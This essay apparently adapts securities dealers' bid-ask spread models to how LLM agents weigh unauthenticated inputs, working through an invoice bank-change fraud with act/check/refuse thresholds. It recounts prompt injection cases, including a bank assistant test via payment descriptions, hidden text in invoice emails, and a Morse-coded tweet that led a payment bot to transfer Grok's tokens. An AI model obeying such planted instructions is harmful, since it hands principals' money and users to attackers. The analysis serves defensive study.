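# How autonomous agents should price the risk that their inputs are adversarial

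## What does it mean to price the risk that an input is hostile?

An LLM agent is a large language model that pursues a task by calling tools, reading the results and taking further actions. Its tools are ordinary software, such as search engines, mailboxes, company databases and payment systems. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Accounts payable departments, which pay firms' bills, were early users of such agents. According to Eftsure's *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money*, a blog post from a vendor in that market, the agents read invoices, match them to purchase orders and prepare payment runs, and in some firms they can start a payment themselves.

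Much of what an agent reads comes from people its principal has never vetted. Input is unauthenticated when the agent has not confirmed its author or authority. Most of this input may well be honest, and the agent needs it to do its job, but some comes from people who want to steer the agent for their own ends. Pricing that risk means giving an input less influence over what the agent believes and does the more likely the input is to be hostile and the more harm a mistake would do. The idea comes from finance, where securities dealers protect themselves against customers who know more than they do. No published work appears to apply the dealers' models to LLM agents, so extending the idea to agents is an argument by analogy that has to be tested against evidence about real attacks.

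### One stream of text

A language model works on a single sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the software around an agent assembles that sequence. The software includes the developer's standing instructions as a system message, along with the conversation so far and descriptions of the tools the model may call. Each time the model calls a tool, the software appends the output as more text, and the model continues from the whole sequence. If the principal tells an agent to deal with the morning's email, the body of every message ends up in the same sequence as that instruction.

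Developers do label the parts of the input, but the labels are tokens too, and the model learns in training how much weight to give them. In April 2024, researchers at OpenAI proposed strengthening this learned weighting by training models to rank a developer's rules above a user's requests, and both above third-party text. Rijo comments that such a ranking expresses a preference and does not partition the input.

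*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands into a field such as a web form. Programmers solved SQL injection by fixing the structure of the database query before inserting the user's text, so that the database never parses the text as a command. This works because SQL has a formal grammar, but English has no grammar that separates an order from a report of an order, and models learn to follow instructions wherever they appear. The paper cites measurements by Zverev and colleagues in which neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably produced that separation.

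A label can record the channel through which a piece of text arrived, for instance that the mailbox tool returned it, but not who wrote the text or whether that person had any right to make the request. Mail systems can check that a message came from a given domain, but an intruder who has taken over a supplier's account will pass that check. So even a model that handled every label perfectly would have no reliable record of who wrote the text.

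### Injected instructions and plain falsehoods

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads while working, to make it act for the attacker. In direct injection, the attacker types the instructions to the model. According to Rijo, the independent researcher Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in September 2022, a day after the data scientist Riley Goodside publicly demonstrated the attack. Rijo adds that Kai Greshake and five co-authors described the indirect form in February 2023, explaining that an attacker could subvert an application without using it, by planting instructions in material it would later fetch.

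The attacker may need very little access. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe testing the assistant of a large European digital bank. They transferred €0.02 to a target account and wrote instructions for the assistant in the payment description, which a stranger can fill in. When the account holder asked a routine question about recent transactions, the software fetched the description along with the other records, and the assistant could then send its own user a tailored phishing message.

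False content, such as a wrong price on a web page, a doctored delivery record or a forged approval, can mislead an agent that believes it without giving the agent any instructions. People have long been targets of this kind of deception. Eftsure recounts that in early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup approved 15 transfers worth about US$25 million after a video call on which every other participant was an AI-generated fake. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of more than a million emails in which the sender posed as the chief executives of many companies and asked their accounts payable departments for nearly $50,000. The emails came with a fabricated invoice and a forged email thread between the chief executive and the software company ServiceNow.

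The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An injected instruction usually pushes the agent towards something its principal never asked for, and a defense can check for that mismatch. A forged invoice may create no mismatch, since paying invoices is the agent's job, so an agent that ignores every injected instruction could still pay it.

Some attackers use both at once. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes emails that Sublime Security, an email-security company, observed on 22 October 2026. The financial controllers who received them saw what looked like ordinary invoice fraud, with a bill for around $88,000 and a discount about to expire. The emails also contained text that no mail program would display, instructing any agent reading the mailbox to forward the message and its attachment to what looked like an accounts payable address. When Sublime tried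 the message on several models, some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some identified the attack and recommended reporting it. Trent reports no case in which the trick worked.

One attack did work in May 2026. Bankrbot, an AI payment bot that carries out cryptocurrency transactions on request, sent a stranger 3 billion DRB tokens from a wallet assigned to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. The tokens were worth roughly $155,000 to $200,000. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the attack. It began with a membership token in Grok's wallet, which had reportedly widened the wallet's transfer rights. The attacker then posted a message to Grok in Morse code. Grok decoded it in a public reply, and Bankrbot carried out the transfer request that the decoded text contained. The attacker's post has since disappeared,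 so this account relies on reports from people who saw it. Bankr's developer said that 80% of the funds were returned.

Grok did some harmless decoding, and Bankrbot received a request from the account that controlled the wallet. Nobody had stolen a key or broken into an account, but the words of the request came from someone with no authority over the money. An earlier version of Bankrbot had ignored all replies from Grok for this reason, but the developers lost that block when they rewrote the software.

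### The invoice email

The running example is a simpler case, in which an agent pays a company's invoices. The agent receives an email whose sender, writing as an existing supplier, says the supplier has changed banks and gives the new account details. The supplier is real and an invoice is due. The email contains no hidden text and nothing addressed to a machine.

*Your attacker has an AI assistant too* (Hardy, 2026) tells the same story with a human payer. The invoice is real and the amount matches the contract. Only the account number has changed, because of an email from the managing director's own address that refers to a thread the two of them really had, and nobody phones to check. According to Dynamic Business' summary of its advice, *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox*, the Australian Cyber Security Centre lists altered bank details among the standard aims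 of this kind of fraud. The centre notes that small businesses are frequent targets because they often approve payments and account changes by email without independent verification.

If the agent obeys every such email, anyone who learns this can collect the company's payments, and the company will still owe the supplier.

If the agent instead ignores every email about a change of bank details, it will keep paying into the old account whenever a supplier really has changed banks. The payment bounces or goes missing, the supplier chases it and may hold back the next delivery, and someone on the staff has to sort out by hand what the agent was there to handle. These losses are harder to see than fraud losses, because police forces and security firms publish figures on fraud, but there seems to be no comparable count of what companies lose by disbelieving honest suppliers. A policy based only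 on the published figures will therefore lean towards refusal.

Neither rule depends on how likely the email is to be forged. Obeying would be a sensible policy if forgeries were very rare and the invoices small, while ignoring such emails would make sense if most were forged. A company between those extremes needs a policy that varies with the case.

### What the price consists of

An input's hostile share, written q, is the probability that it is adversarial, given everything the agent has observed about it. The discount is how much the agent reduces the input's allowed influence on its beliefs or actions because the input may be hostile. A trader takes a discount in money, but an agent can take one in other ways, three of which appear in the invoice email.

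The agent can demand more evidence. It might compare the message with the supplier's earlier correspondence, or look for a second document that mentions the new bank. These checks take little effort, but they help only to the extent that the evidence is hard to fake. In the campaign that Microsoft described, the attackers forged an email thread to supply such evidence. The company's researchers said that the purpose of combining several kinds of false confirmation in one message was to "reduce recipient skepticism" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails*).

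The agent can take a smaller action, such as recording the new details as pending and holding the payment until the due date, or sending a small part of the sum and waiting for the supplier to acknowledge it. This keeps the loss small or nil if the email is forged, though the supplier waits a little if it is genuine.

Or the agent can check before acting, for example by having someone call the supplier on the number already on file. This is an outside check, which confirms a claim by a means the author of the input does not control. A number printed in the email would not qualify. A call takes staff time and delays the payment, so a company would not want one for every trivial message.

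To price the risk rather than merely be cautious, an agent should demand more support as q and the harm the action could do increase. Given the same email, it needs hardly any support to note in the file that a supplier reports a new bank, but a good deal to redirect a year's payments. Trent's advice to companies is similar. He treats an agent that can only summarise and draft as a lower risk than one that can forward, send or pay, and would require human controls and a call-back for changes of bank details. Even seemingly harmless actions carry some risk, though. In the Bunq test, the assistant only had to answer a question about transactions, and the answer itself could carry the attack to the user.

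Pricing the risk means accepting some losses. A company that requires little enough proof for honest suppliers to get paid on time will sometimes pay a forger, and it should set the requirement knowing that. Security engineers often aim for a stricter design, in which an untrusted email can never trigger a payment to a new account. They may well be right for an action that dangerous, and in pricing terms their rule requires more proof than any unauthenticated message can provide. But vendors do not promise that strictness for the problem as a whole. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* describes injection as "more like a risk to manage than a problem to fully solve".

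### Two measures

Researchers who test agents against attack report two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that produce the action the attacker wanted. Task completion, which some papers call utility, is the share of legitimate tasks the agent finishes correctly. Neither number means much alone, because an agent that ignores every email has an attack success rate of zero but completes none of the tasks that depend on email. Narisetty and colleagues quote results for CaMeL, a system that controls an agent's actions from outside the model. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in the material an agent reads during ordinary tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack and blocked every injection of the kind it was built to stop. The undefended agent completed 84%.

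An attack's success rate also depends on whether researchers count each attempt separately or count each scenario, with the attacker free to try again. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic has since superseded, Narisetty and colleagues cite a success rate of 4.7% when the attacker had one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. An attacker who can send the invoice email again next week has a success rate closer to the later figures than to the first.

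Neither measure captures the whole price. If the agent holds an honest supplier's payment for three days while someone makes a phone call, a benchmark will normally score the task as complete. But the supplier was still paid late because the agent could not tell it apart from a forger.

A securities dealer is in a similar position when a customer offers to sell. The customer may need cash or may know that the price is about to fall, and the dealer cannot tell which. The dealer buys from both kinds of customer at one price, a little lower than it would pay someone it knew was selling only for cash. It uses its gains from the customers who need cash to cover its losses to those who know more.

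## Why do dealers quote a spread to customers they cannot tell apart?

A securities dealer offers to buy an asset at one price, the bid, and to sell it at a higher price, the ask. The gap between them is the bid-ask spread. Part of the spread covers ordinary costs such as staff, clearing fees and the risk of holding stock that may lose value. But even a dealer with no such costs, in a market where competition has eliminated profit, would need a spread because some customers know more than the dealer does.

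Dealers quote a spread because their losses to informed traders would otherwise put them out of business. The idea goes back to a short 1971 article in the *Financial Analysts Journal*, which Jack Treynor wrote under the name Walter Bagehot. The journal later republished it under his own name as *The Only Game in Town* (Treynor, 1995). *The Only Game in Town Trader Description* (Brigida, 2022) summarises the article's three types of customer. Informed traders know something about the asset's value that the market does not. Liquidity traders have other reasons to trade, such as needing cash. A third group wrongly think they have special information, and the dealer generally gains from them as it does from liquidity traders.

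Copeland and Galai (1983) formalized this in *Information Effects on the Bid‐Ask Spread*. Their dealer chooses the spread that maximizes its expected revenue from liquidity traders minus its expected losses to informed traders. They also compared a quote to a pair of options, contracts that give the holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell at a fixed price. A dealer who offers to sell at 55 and buy at 45 gives both rights to every customer, and customers gain most from them when they have learned that the asset is worth far more than 55 or far less than 45. These rights are worth more when the price is volatile, so the dealer needs a wider spread on volatile assets.

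Copeland and Galai assumed that private information became public immediately after each trade. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, let trading continue while the information was private, so the dealer could learn from what its customers did. They also set the dealer's costs and expected profit to zero, which leaves the customers' information as the only reason for a spread.

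### The simplest case

In Glosten and Milgrom's model, anonymous customers arrive one at a time. Each can buy one unit at the ask, sell one unit at the bid, or leave. The dealer can change both prices before the next customer arrives. A second dealer with the same information would undercut any quote that left a profit, so competition moves the ask and the bid until the dealer breaks even on average.

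Suppose the asset will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chance. A share m of the customers are informed, meaning they know which. They buy if the value is 100 and sell if it is 0. The rest are liquidity traders, who accept any price and are equally likely to buy or sell.

If the asset is worth 100, the next customer buys with probability m + (1 − m)/2, which equals (1 + m)/2. If it is worth 0, only liquidity traders buy, and the probability is (1 − m)/2. Since the two values were initially equally likely, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (1 + m)/2 that the asset is worth 100, given that a customer wants to buy it. The dealer sets the ask at the asset's expected value given a buy order, which is 50(1 + m). The same reasoning gives a bid of 50(1 − m), so the spread is 100m.

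With m = 0.1, the dealer quotes 45 and 55. One in ten of the customers who buy at 55 is informed, and the dealer loses 45 on that sale because the asset is worth 100. The other nine are liquidity traders, and the dealer gains an average of 5 from each because the asset is worth 50 on average when they buy. The losses and gains cancel, since 0.1 × 45 = 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

The ask is the expected value of the asset given that someone wants to buy it. The dealer's estimate is 50 before anyone arrives, but a request to buy is evidence that the asset is worth more, so the dealer sets the ask above 50 in advance. Glosten and Milgrom say the dealer never regrets a trade, because the price it received already equals its revised estimate.

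This step is easy to forget. Treynor (1981), in *What Does It Take to Win the Trading Game?*, observed that investors tend to think of the person on the other side of a trade as a random draw from all investors, when that person comes from the much smaller group with a reason to trade. He thought this mistake cost them far more than commissions and taxes. The agent that pays invoices should likewise consider the share of forgeries among emails that announce a new bank account, which may be far higher than the share among suppliers' emails in general.

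After selling one unit at 55, the dealer estimates the asset's value at 55. If the next customer also wants to buy, the probability that the asset is worth 100 becomes 0.55 × 0.55 divided by (0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45), or 0.599, so the new ask is about 59.9. If the next customer wants to sell, the two requests cancel out, and the new bid is 50. In general, each purchase multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by (1 + m)/(1 − m), and each sale divides them by the same factor.

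The dealer therefore works out the truth over time, though slowly. Only informed traders' trades carry information about the asset's value, and the dealer loses money on those trades. With m = 0.1, the dealer needs 15 more purchases than sales to be 95% sure that the asset is worth 100. If the asset really is worth 100, this takes about 150 trades on average. With m = 0.2, the first spread is twice as wide, but about 40 trades are enough. Glosten and Milgrom found that, when the informed share is small, doubling it roughly doubles the spread at any given estimate and cuts the time needed to a quarter.

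### When trade stops

Liquidity traders, who trade for reasons other than private information, keep the market open. Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* that rational traders whose only reason to trade is private information will not trade, because one side's willingness to trade is evidence that the other side should refuse.

The liquidity traders in the example above accept any price, so the market never closes. Even if 90% of customers were informed, the dealer could quote 5 and 95 and break even. But many real customers would rather wait, or sell something else, than pay a spread like that. When they leave, the remaining customers are more likely to be informed, and the dealer has to widen the spread again.

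Suppose half of the liquidity traders will tolerate a half-spread of up to 8 (the distance from 50 to either quote), and the other half will tolerate up to 30. Let s be the share of liquidity traders who stay. The informed then make up m/(m + (1 − m)s) of the people who actually trade, and the break-even half-spread is 50 times that:

half-spread = 50m / (m + (1 − m)s)

While everyone stays, s is 1 and the half-spread is 50m, which reaches 8 when m is 0.16. With more informed traders than that, the less tolerant group leaves, s falls to one half, and the half-spread becomes 100m/(1 + m).

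| Informed share of customers (m) | Liquidity traders who stay | Half-spread | Bid and ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | all | 5.0 | 45.0 and 55.0 |
| 0.16 | all | 8.0 | 42.0 and 58.0 |
| 0.20 | half | 16.7 | 33.3 and 66.7 |
| 0.30 | half | 23.1 | 26.9 and 73.1 |
| 0.40 | half | 28.6 | 21.4 and 78.6 |
| 0.45 | none | – | no trade |

The half-spread jumps from 8 to almost 14 as m passes 0.16, although the mix of customers has hardly changed. The more tolerant group leaves when the half-spread, now 100m/(1 + m), passes 30, at m = 3/7, or about 0.43. Trade then stops altogether, even though 57% of potential customers had no private information, because no price both protects the dealer from informed customers and is acceptable to anyone else.

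The share of informed traders that leaves a dealer without a workable quote depends on how readily liquidity traders stop trading as prices get worse. In one of Glosten and Milgrom's examples, an informed share of 30% can be enough to leave the dealer with no workable ask. The dealer can still quote a bid in that example because liquidity traders' willingness to sell falls more slowly than their willingness to buy as the price gets worse.

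The spread may also depend on what traders expect it to be. *Market microstructure*, a survey by Biais, Glosten and Spatt, describes a 2005 model by Dow in which the same market can settle at different levels of activity. If liquidity traders expect a narrow spread, they trade a lot, and a narrow spread is enough to cover the dealer's losses. If they expect a wide one, many stay away, and the dealer needs the wide spread to cover its losses. The example above also allows two outcomes. With m = 0.12, the dealer breaks even at a half-spread of 6, which keeps everyone trading, and at 10.7, which drives off the less tolerant group. Glosten and Milgrom assume that competition between dealers leads to the lower one.

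When a market closes, trades also stop bringing private information into the price. Glosten and Milgrom point out that the market will then stay closed until the informed traders leave or their information gets out some other way. Each customer who doesn't trade deprives later customers of information, and neither that customer nor the dealer has any reason to take this effect into account. Glosten and Milgrom suggest that everyone could gain if the dealer accepted losses on some trades and recouped them on others. An exchange might arrange this by giving one dealer some monopoly power while limiting its spread.

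An agent that refuses every email about a change of bank details is like the closed market. It never learns which emails were genuine, so it gathers no evidence that could justify a milder policy. Occasional phone checks would supply that evidence, even when a check costs more than the payment is worth.

### Why larger trades get worse prices

Glosten and Milgrom allow only trades of one unit. *Price, Trade Size, and Information in Securities Markets* (Easley and O'Hara, 1987) lets customers choose between a small and a large trade. Someone who knows the asset is mispriced wants to trade as much as possible at any given price, while someone who needs cash has no such preference. A large order is therefore more likely to come from an informed trader, and the dealer gives it a worse price.

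Suppose again that the asset is worth 0 or 100 and that one trade in ten comes from an informed trader. The uninformed traders divide equally into small buyers, large buyers, small sellers and large sellers. If informed traders make only large trades, the dealer can buy and sell small amounts at 50 with no spread, but it has to buy large amounts at about 41 and sell them at about 59. A trader who knows the asset is worthless then gains 50 per unit by selling a small amount and about 41 per unit by selling a large one. The large sale earns more in total if it is more than about 1.22 times the size of the small one.

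If uninformed customers make fewer large trades, the dealer has more reason to suspect that a large trade comes from an informed trader. When only one uninformed customer in twenty wants to sell a large amount, the bid for that amount drops to about 24, and informed traders will trade only the large amount if it is more than twice the small one. If it is smaller than that, they make some small trades as well, and customers who trade small amounts have to pay a spread too. Small customers therefore benefit when more uninformed customers trade large amounts, because informed traders then get a better price on large trades and have less reason to make small ones.

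Easley and O'Hara also explain why a share price usually falls after a very large sale and then partly recovers. In their model, the dealer does not know whether there is any private information on a given day. A large sale makes the dealer think there probably is, so it lowers its quotes. If a small trade follows, the dealer becomes less sure that there was private information and raises its quotes somewhat.

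This suggests that a large request to an agent may be more likely to be forged, as well as more costly if it is, because a forger with one chance would prefer the larger sum. How much more likely depends on how the forger expects the agent to react. Easley and O'Hara's informed traders maximise their profit on each trade separately, whereas the strategic trader in Kyle's 1985 model limits his orders because he knows that large ones move the price against him.

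### How well the models fit the data

The existence of a spread cannot confirm these models, because every dealer has some costs to cover. Price changes after a trade are more informative. If the spread only covers costs, the dealer learns nothing from a purchase at the ask, and the price tends to drop back when the next seller arrives. If the spread exists because some customers know more than the dealer, the price has no such tendency. In the example with m = 0.1, the trade after a purchase at 55 takes place at either 59.9 or 50, and the probability-weighted average of the two is exactly 55.

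Glosten and Harris (1988), in *Estimating the Components of the Bid/Ask Spread*, used this difference to divide the spread into two parts. They had prices of common stocks on the New York Stock Exchange from 1981 to 1983, but no record of whether the buyer or the seller had started each trade, so they inferred this from price reversals. They could not reject the hypothesis that a significant part of the spread came from private information, or that this part grew with order size. Failing to reject a hypothesis is modest support for it, and they acknowledged that other models might fit the same data.

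The later studies that Biais and colleagues survey mostly support the same conclusion. Trades permanently affect prices. Spreads widen around company earnings announcements, when some people are likely to know the figures early. New York dealers on average lost money on the stock they held and made it up from the spread, as Treynor had described. However, one study applied the usual method to closed-end funds, which are companies that hold a portfolio of securities. Traders can have little private information about what such a fund is worth, yet the method still attributed a large part of the spread to private information. Biais and colleagues conclude that either the information concerns something other than the fund's current value, or the statistical models are wrong. They also cite a finding that the occurrence of a trade carries information but its size does not, which fits poorly with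 Easley and O'Hara's model.

A recent test comes from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on future events. A Kalshi contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so it is almost exactly the asset in the simplest case, with prices in cents. The exchange also records which side started each trade. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) studied 41.6 million Kalshi trades. It compared markets about a single company or person, where a few insiders may know the answer, with markets about things like inflation or the S&P 500 share index, where nobody is likely to know it.

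One of the single-name markets asked whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. His stepson had mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, and according to the *Wall Street Journal*, members of the fraternity traded on what they heard. The price of YES fell from about 70 cents to 30. Across the sample, orders moved prices more in single-name markets than in broad ones, and almost all of the effect was permanent. Spreads were also wider in single-name markets, but the difference appeared only when Bartlett and O'Hara restricted the comparison to trades made within minutes of a recorded quote. So far, these results match Glosten and Milgrom's prediction.

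But the spreads were too narrow to protect dealers from informed traders in the way the model describes. At a price of 50 cents with 20% of traders informed, the dealer needs a half-spread of 10 cents, which is the 50m of the simplest case. The average half-spread on Kalshi was about 3 cents, enough to cover an informed share of only 6%. The 20% is illustrative, so the exact shortfall is unknown. Dealers also earned more where insiders were most active, making 1.91 cents per contract in single-name markets against 0.82 cents in the broad ones. If the spread were their only protection, they should have earned less in the single-name markets. The earnings figures assume that dealers hold their positions until the event is decided, which records from Polymarket, a similar exchange, suggest they usually do.

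The dealers' profits came from overconfident customers. In single-name markets, customers chose YES for 61% of contracts, but only 32.5% of contracts settled YES. The dealers took the other side and usually won. These customers are the third type in Treynor's article, people who think they know something and don't. Bartlett and O'Hara found that they overpaid most in the markets with the most informed trading. In the Bezos market, the dealers still made $29,274 overall.

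This protection sometimes fails. In another market, traders bet on whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" in its earnings interview. A co-chief executive said "Warner Brothers", and the price of YES jumped. Traders who had read the rules realised that this wording did not count and bought NO in large numbers, and the dealers lost $85,407 during the interview. Dealers can get some warning in single-name markets, where a run of orders on one side predicted losses for them, even though no single order revealed what the customer knew. Such runs did not predict losses in the broad markets.

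The Kalshi results support the models' accounting more than their prediction about spreads. Dealers have to cover losses to informed traders with gains from everyone else, but those gains need not come from the spread. Bartlett and O'Hara also point out that an informed trade costs the dealer more on Kalshi than on a stock exchange, where the price typically moves a few cents against the dealer. On Kalshi, a dealer who sells YES at 57 cents to someone who knows the outcome loses 43 cents. An agent that pays a forged invoice can similarly lose the whole payment, and it has no overconfident customers to make up the difference.

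## When should an agent act on, check or refuse an unauthenticated input?

A dealer who distrusts customers can offer them a worse price. An agent that reads an email about new bank details has no price to change, so it must act on the email, have someone check it, or refuse it. The dealer's reasoning still gives the agent, by analogy, a rule for choosing. People have long used versions of the rule's formulas in medicine and fraud control.

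### Acting or refusing

Let G be what the principal gains if the agent acts on an honest input, L what the principal loses if the agent acts on a hostile one, and q the hostile share. Refusing counts as zero. An agent that acts gains G with probability 1 − q and loses L with probability q, so the average value of acting is

(1 − q)G − qL

This is positive when qL is less than (1 − q)G, which rearranges to

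q < G / (G + L)

The dealer breaks even at the same point. In the earlier example, with 5 to gain and 45 to lose, it broke even when the informed share was 5/(5 + 45), or one in ten. The dealer reached that point by adjusting its price, which changes both the gain and the loss. But an agent's task largely fixes G and L, so the agent can only judge whether q is low enough.

Suppose that paying an invoice on time and to the right account is worth $20 to the company, and that paying a forger costs it $10,000. An agent that can't check an emailed invoice should pay it only if the probability of forgery, q, is below 20/10,020, or about 1 in 500.

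G and L have to be measured from the same starting point, which people often get wrong. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) found this mistake in the cost table for a dataset of German loan applicants. The table assigned a cost of 1 to turning away a good customer and 0 to turning away a bad one, though the bank's cash flow is the same either way. Elkan recommends counting every gain and loss from the decision-maker's position just before the decision. In the invoice example, only the difference between acting and refusing matters, so if paying an honest supplier brings a benefit of $5 and refusing it causes $15 of trouble, G is $20.

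Elkan also gives a credit card example, in which a bank earns 2% on a legitimate purchase it approves and loses the full amount of a fraudulent one. Refusing a legitimate purchase costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20 because it prevents further fraud. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 purchase if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $10,000 purchase if it is above about 2%. It will therefore refuse some large purchases that are very probably legitimate.

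### Adding a check

Now suppose the agent can get a reliable outside check, such as the phone call to the supplier, at a cost of c. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) mentions other possibilities, such as cryptographic proof of who sent a message, a question to the user, or a comparison with external records. An agent that checks pays c every time, then acts if the input is honest and refuses if it isn't. Checking is therefore worth

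(1 − q)G − c

Checking costs c. It saves an average of qL compared with acting straight away, so it is better than acting when q is above c/L. It gains an average of (1 − q)G compared with refusing, so it is better than refusing when q is below 1 − c/G. The agent should therefore act when q is below c/L, refuse when q is above 1 − c/G, and check in between.

There is a range in between only if c/L is less than 1 − c/G, which rearranges to

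c < GL / (G + L)

If a check uses resources worth more than this, it is never worthwhile, and the agent should either act or refuse. When L is much larger than G, the limit is only slightly below G. However much harm a forgery could do, refusing is better than running a check that uses more than the honest input is worth.

In the invoice example, a phone call costs $3, well below the limit of $19.96, so calls are worth considering. The agent should pay without a call if q is below 0.03%, refuse if q is above 85%, and otherwise have someone call. Because the middle range is so wide, the agent needs only a rough estimate of q. It should ask for the call whether it puts q at 1% or at 50%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a paper on combining forecasts, makes the general point that a mismatched rule adds loss only where its probability leads to a different action from the right one.

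Doctors have used this kind of rule for decades. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derived two threshold probabilities of disease from the reliability and risks of a test and the benefits and risks of a treatment. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the higher one, and tests first in between. Chow published the machine learning equivalent in 1970. As stated in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a classifier should decline to answer when the probability of a positive case is between c and 1 − c, which is the agent's rule with G and L both equal to 1.

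Derner (2026) applies this approach to robots in *CATWAY*. The robot's software estimates whether an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and an instruction from someone with no right to give it counts as unsafe. The penalty is 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one and 1 for asking about a clear one. Asking about an unsafe one has a penalty of 2, because someone who insists may talk the robot into carrying it out. If the only doubt is whether the instruction is clear or unsafe, then under these penalties the robot should act when the probability of "unsafe" is below 1/19, refuse when it is above 3/5, and ask in between.

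Derner tested the method on three small language models. On household instructions, its average loss was 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives, one of which only told the model how much loss each mistake would cause. In unfamiliar settings, the method's loss was significantly lower in only about half of the comparisons, but it was never significantly higher. The method carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions.

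### Which messages to count

The agent has to take the request itself into account, as a dealer takes a buy order into account when setting an ask price, so q should be the hostile share of inputs that contain the same request.

Suppose a company receives 10,000 messages, of which 10 are hostile, so q is 0.1% on average. Of the 10,000, 160 ask to change a supplier's bank details, and 8 of those are hostile. For a message with that request, q is 8/160, or 5%. For the other 9,840 messages, it is about 0.02%.

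Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Eight in ten hostile messages ask for a change of bank details, but only 152 of the 9,990 honest ones do, or about 1.5%. A hostile message is about 53 times as likely as an honest one to make this request, so the request raises the odds of hostility from 1 to 999 to 1 to 19.

| Response to a change of bank details | Apparent value, using the average q of 0.1% | Actual value, at q of 5% |
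|---|---|---|
| Act | $9.98 | −$481 |
| Check | $16.98 | $16 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |

An agent that cannot check and relies on the average will obey these emails, expecting to gain about $10 from each. It will instead lose an average of $481 per email, or almost $77,000 over all 160. An agent that can check avoids this mistake here, because calling is the best choice at either value of q. But if a forgery cost only $2,000, the average would be low enough for the agent to skip the call, and it would lose $81 per email when it could have gained $16.

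Treating every message as if q were 5% would also be a mistake. The company would spend $29,520 on calls about the other 9,840 messages to catch two hostile ones. Even if each hostile message could do $10,000 of damage, the calls would cost more than they saved.

Suppose an agent is summarising a web page, and a good summary is worth $1 while a misleading one costs $5. The agent should then summarise the page unless q is above 1/6, or about 17%. That threshold is more than three times the hostile share at which obeying the bank-details email loses $481. A $3 call isn't worthwhile here, because no check is worth more than 83 cents.

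These figures assume that a bad summary is the worst that can happen. If the agent can also make payments while it reads the page, an injected instruction could trigger a payment, and L might be $10,000 again. With G still at $1, the agent should read the page only if q is below 0.01%. L depends on everything the agent can do after reading the input, so a company can make reading much safer by removing the payment tool first.

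Several designs limit L in this way or judge actions by it. *SoK* (2025), a review of how far to trust agents and what to permit them, scores an action's risk by the worst of three things: how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to undo, and how far its effects could spread. The agent may go ahead only if the score is below the current level of trust. *RATION* (2026) describes a monitor that enforces limits on tool calls, such as $200 per transfer or three emails in total. Such limits cap the loss even if the agent has badly misjudged q, but a per-transfer limit isn't enough by itself, because fifty $200 transfers also come to $10,000.

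A smaller action helps only if it reduces L by a larger proportion than G. If paying half of an invoice halves both, the threshold G/(G + L) doesn't change. Holding the payment until the due date works better, because it preserves most of the gain and risks no money in the meantime.

### How far the comparison with dealers goes

| Dealer | Agent |
|---|---|
| Informed trader | Hostile author |
| Liquidity trader | Honest author, such as a supplier that really has changed banks |
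| Informed share of customers | Hostile share of inputs that make the same request |
| Ask price: the asset's expected value, given that someone wants to buy | The expected value of acting, given that someone has made this request |
| Spread | Discount: a demand for evidence, a smaller action or a check |
| Trade size | Size of the action requested |
| Market shutdown | Refusing every request of that kind |
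| No equivalent in the basic model, where customers are anonymous | Outside check |

The match is closest for the ask price. It is also good for trade size, because a larger request raises L and, as in Easley and O'Hara's model, may raise q.

The spread is a looser match because the dealer collects it. When an agent delays a supplier's payment or has someone make a phone call, the supplier or the company is worse off and nobody collects anything. An agent therefore cannot recover its losses by being more suspicious of everyone, so it has more reason than a dealer to be selective.

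A shutdown may also be less harmful for an agent than for a market. Liquidity traders who leave a market lose the chance to trade, but suppliers who tire of proving that their emails are genuine might report changes through a secure portal instead. If half of the 152 honest senders did so, the hostile share of the remaining emails would rise from 5% to 9.5%, much as the dealer's share of informed traders rises when liquidity traders leave. Once all the honest senders had moved, the company could refuse every such email without rejecting a genuine one.

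*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) applies related economics to AI agents. It starts from Akerlof's 1970 analysis of markets in which sellers know more about quality than buyers do, and considers an agent that hires another from a public directory but cannot verify the claims in its directory entry. The remedies it takes from economics are screening, reputation and costly signals of quality. These help an agent decide whom to hire, while the dealer models help it decide whether to act on a message that has already arrived. Economists have also let learning algorithms set a dealer's quotes, but those algorithms trade securities and do not read messages from strangers.

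### Discounting beliefs and discounting actions

An agent may have good reason to believe a message and still have no business acting on it. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, work out how to discount a belief. In ordinary Bayesian updating, a reader considers how likely the message would be in each possible state of the world. Noor and Yang replace that likelihood, σ, with a mixture:

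τσ + (1 − τ)ρ

Here τ is the reader's trust that the message comes from its apparent source, and ρ is the likelihood of the message if it comes from another source.

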